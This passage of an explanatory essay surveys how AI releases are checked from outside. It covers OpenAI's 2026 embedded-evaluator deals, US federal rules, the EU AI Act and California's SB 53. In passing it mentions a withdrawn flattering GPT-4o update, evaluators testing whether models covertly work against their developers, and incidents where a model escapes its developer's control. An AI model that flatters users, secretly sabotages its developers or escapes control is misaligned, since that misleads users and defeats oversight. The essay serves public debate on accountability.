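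That sort of objection is more useful before the system is built. For *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues surveyed 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. The app existed only as sketches. Two-thirds said they would probably use it, privacy was the most common worry, and 65.5% named cost as the main obstacle to following its advice. The researchers turned the answers into a chart that links each concern to a provisional design requirement and to the likely consequence of ignoring it. Developers could still ignore the requirements, but they would not have to discard a finished model to meet them.

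### What companies have changed

Companies have invited the public to test AI systems for years. Deng and colleagues list Twitter's 2021 contest to find bias in its image-cropping tool, Google's 2022 AI Test Kitchen, where people could try experimental chatbots and report problems, and OpenAI's ChatGPT feedback contest the same year. One of their interviewees had built a site where users could test a chatbot before its release. In each case the company decided what to do with the reports.

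OpenAI promised opt-in trials after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, but it is unclear whether it ever opened them. Because it set no deadline, no one could say at any point that it had broken the promise.

The company did limit access to a new model in June 2026, but at the request of the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, reported that the preview went to a "small group of trusted partners". An outside body therefore influenced this staged release, but the testers were approved customers, not volunteers from the public, and the review concerned cybersecurity.

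#### Outside evaluators in late 2026

Specialist evaluators have gained more access than users have. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside groups early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate. Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside tests across the industry often covered only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

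After details of that incident became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, the company said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the terms that OpenAI and its partners published, and two of the partners posted their own accounts.

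| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
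| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that give Transluce no power to delay a release. Its staff can read a model's raw reasoning and examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

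Apollo has similar protections. Mowshowitz quotes its statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

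In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

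According to Constantin, Anthropic will instead pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to embed evaluators, although Accenture is also a large customer for Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist. Transluce's unpaid pilot avoids that conflict of interest, but an organisation can't do much unpaid work without another source of money.

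These evaluators study deception, sabotage and monitoring, and are better suited to this than a panel of volunteers. But nothing in the published terms would lead them to discover that a chatbot gives carers the wrong earnings limit.

### What the law requires

#### Federal agencies in the United States

Memo M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, sets rules for AI that federal agencies use in decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. Where appropriate, the agency must also consult end users and the public and take their feedback into account. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced directed agencies to consult affected communities.

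An agency may therefore gather feedback through usability testing before it adopts a system, but it can also meet the requirement in other ways, such as by inviting written comments. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. But the agency itself judges whether it has taken enough account of feedback, and no tester can insist on a particular change. The memo also binds agencies only as customers, so a developer can still release the same system to everyone else.

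#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets public benefits, to test them before putting them on the market, but it does not require the testers to be users. A developer may choose to run a trial in real conditions if it has approval from a national authority and, in most cases, participants' informed consent. The authority can suspend or end the trial, and the developer must deal with any serious incident or stop the trial.

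A public body that wants to use a high-risk system must first assess its effects on fundamental rights and notify the authority of the results. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but the binding article does not require it. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, but do not have to give them a vote on the decision.

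Constantin contrasts Anthropic's Accenture contract with European practice, in which bodies without a commercial stake assess products. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, however, the developer assesses its own compliance. Outside authorities have more power after release, when anyone can complain to them and they can order a developer to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions.

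Different rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. As Constantin notes, their developers have had to carry out adversarial testing, assess systemic risks and report incidents since August 2025. The Act does not require developers to let users test a model before release. Users cannot overrule a developer, but the Commission can, by demanding that it restrict or withdraw a model.

#### California

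California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law does not require user testing.

The law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from both developers and the public. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as a death caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, so a carer who received bad advice would have nothing to report. The state can fine developers that fail to report incidents or break their own published frameworks, but the law does not require anyone to withdraw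 a model because of a report from the public.

### Which arrangements replace self-regulation

Most arrangements that companies have adopted only inform self-regulation, because they give no outside body the power to overrule the developer. User audits, feedback contests, opt-in trials and embedded evaluators can give a company better information, and evaluators who are allowed to publish can embarrass it. SB 53 adds a duty to disclose. In each case the developer can still release the system despite the findings. A government's request for a delay, as with GPT-5.6, can be more persuasive than any of these, but it depends on the government in office choosing to make it.

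In the EU, developers decide whether to release most high-risk AI systems, and authorities can remove them from the market later. Under economists' two-stage rule, a regulator would instead make the initial decision, ordering a limited trial and then permitting or forbidding full release. The EU's real-world trials resemble the first stage of this rule, but they are optional, and a developer does not need the authority's permission to sell the system afterwards.

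Under Oakland's ordinance, the city council must hear from an independent body and then decide whether the police department can start using a technology. This takes the decision away from the police department, but the company that makes the technology still decides whether to release it and can sell it to other cities. If enough cities had such a rule, though, a developer would have a strong commercial reason to meet their conditions before release.

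None of these arrangements both has ordinary users test a general-purpose chatbot before release and requires an outside body to rule on the result. For a narrower system, a customer could get close to this through its contract. A welfare office could require its supplier to test every update before it goes live, using tests written with carers and benefit applicants, and could refuse any version that failed. The applicants would gain real influence if the contract also let their representatives, not only the office, stop an update.
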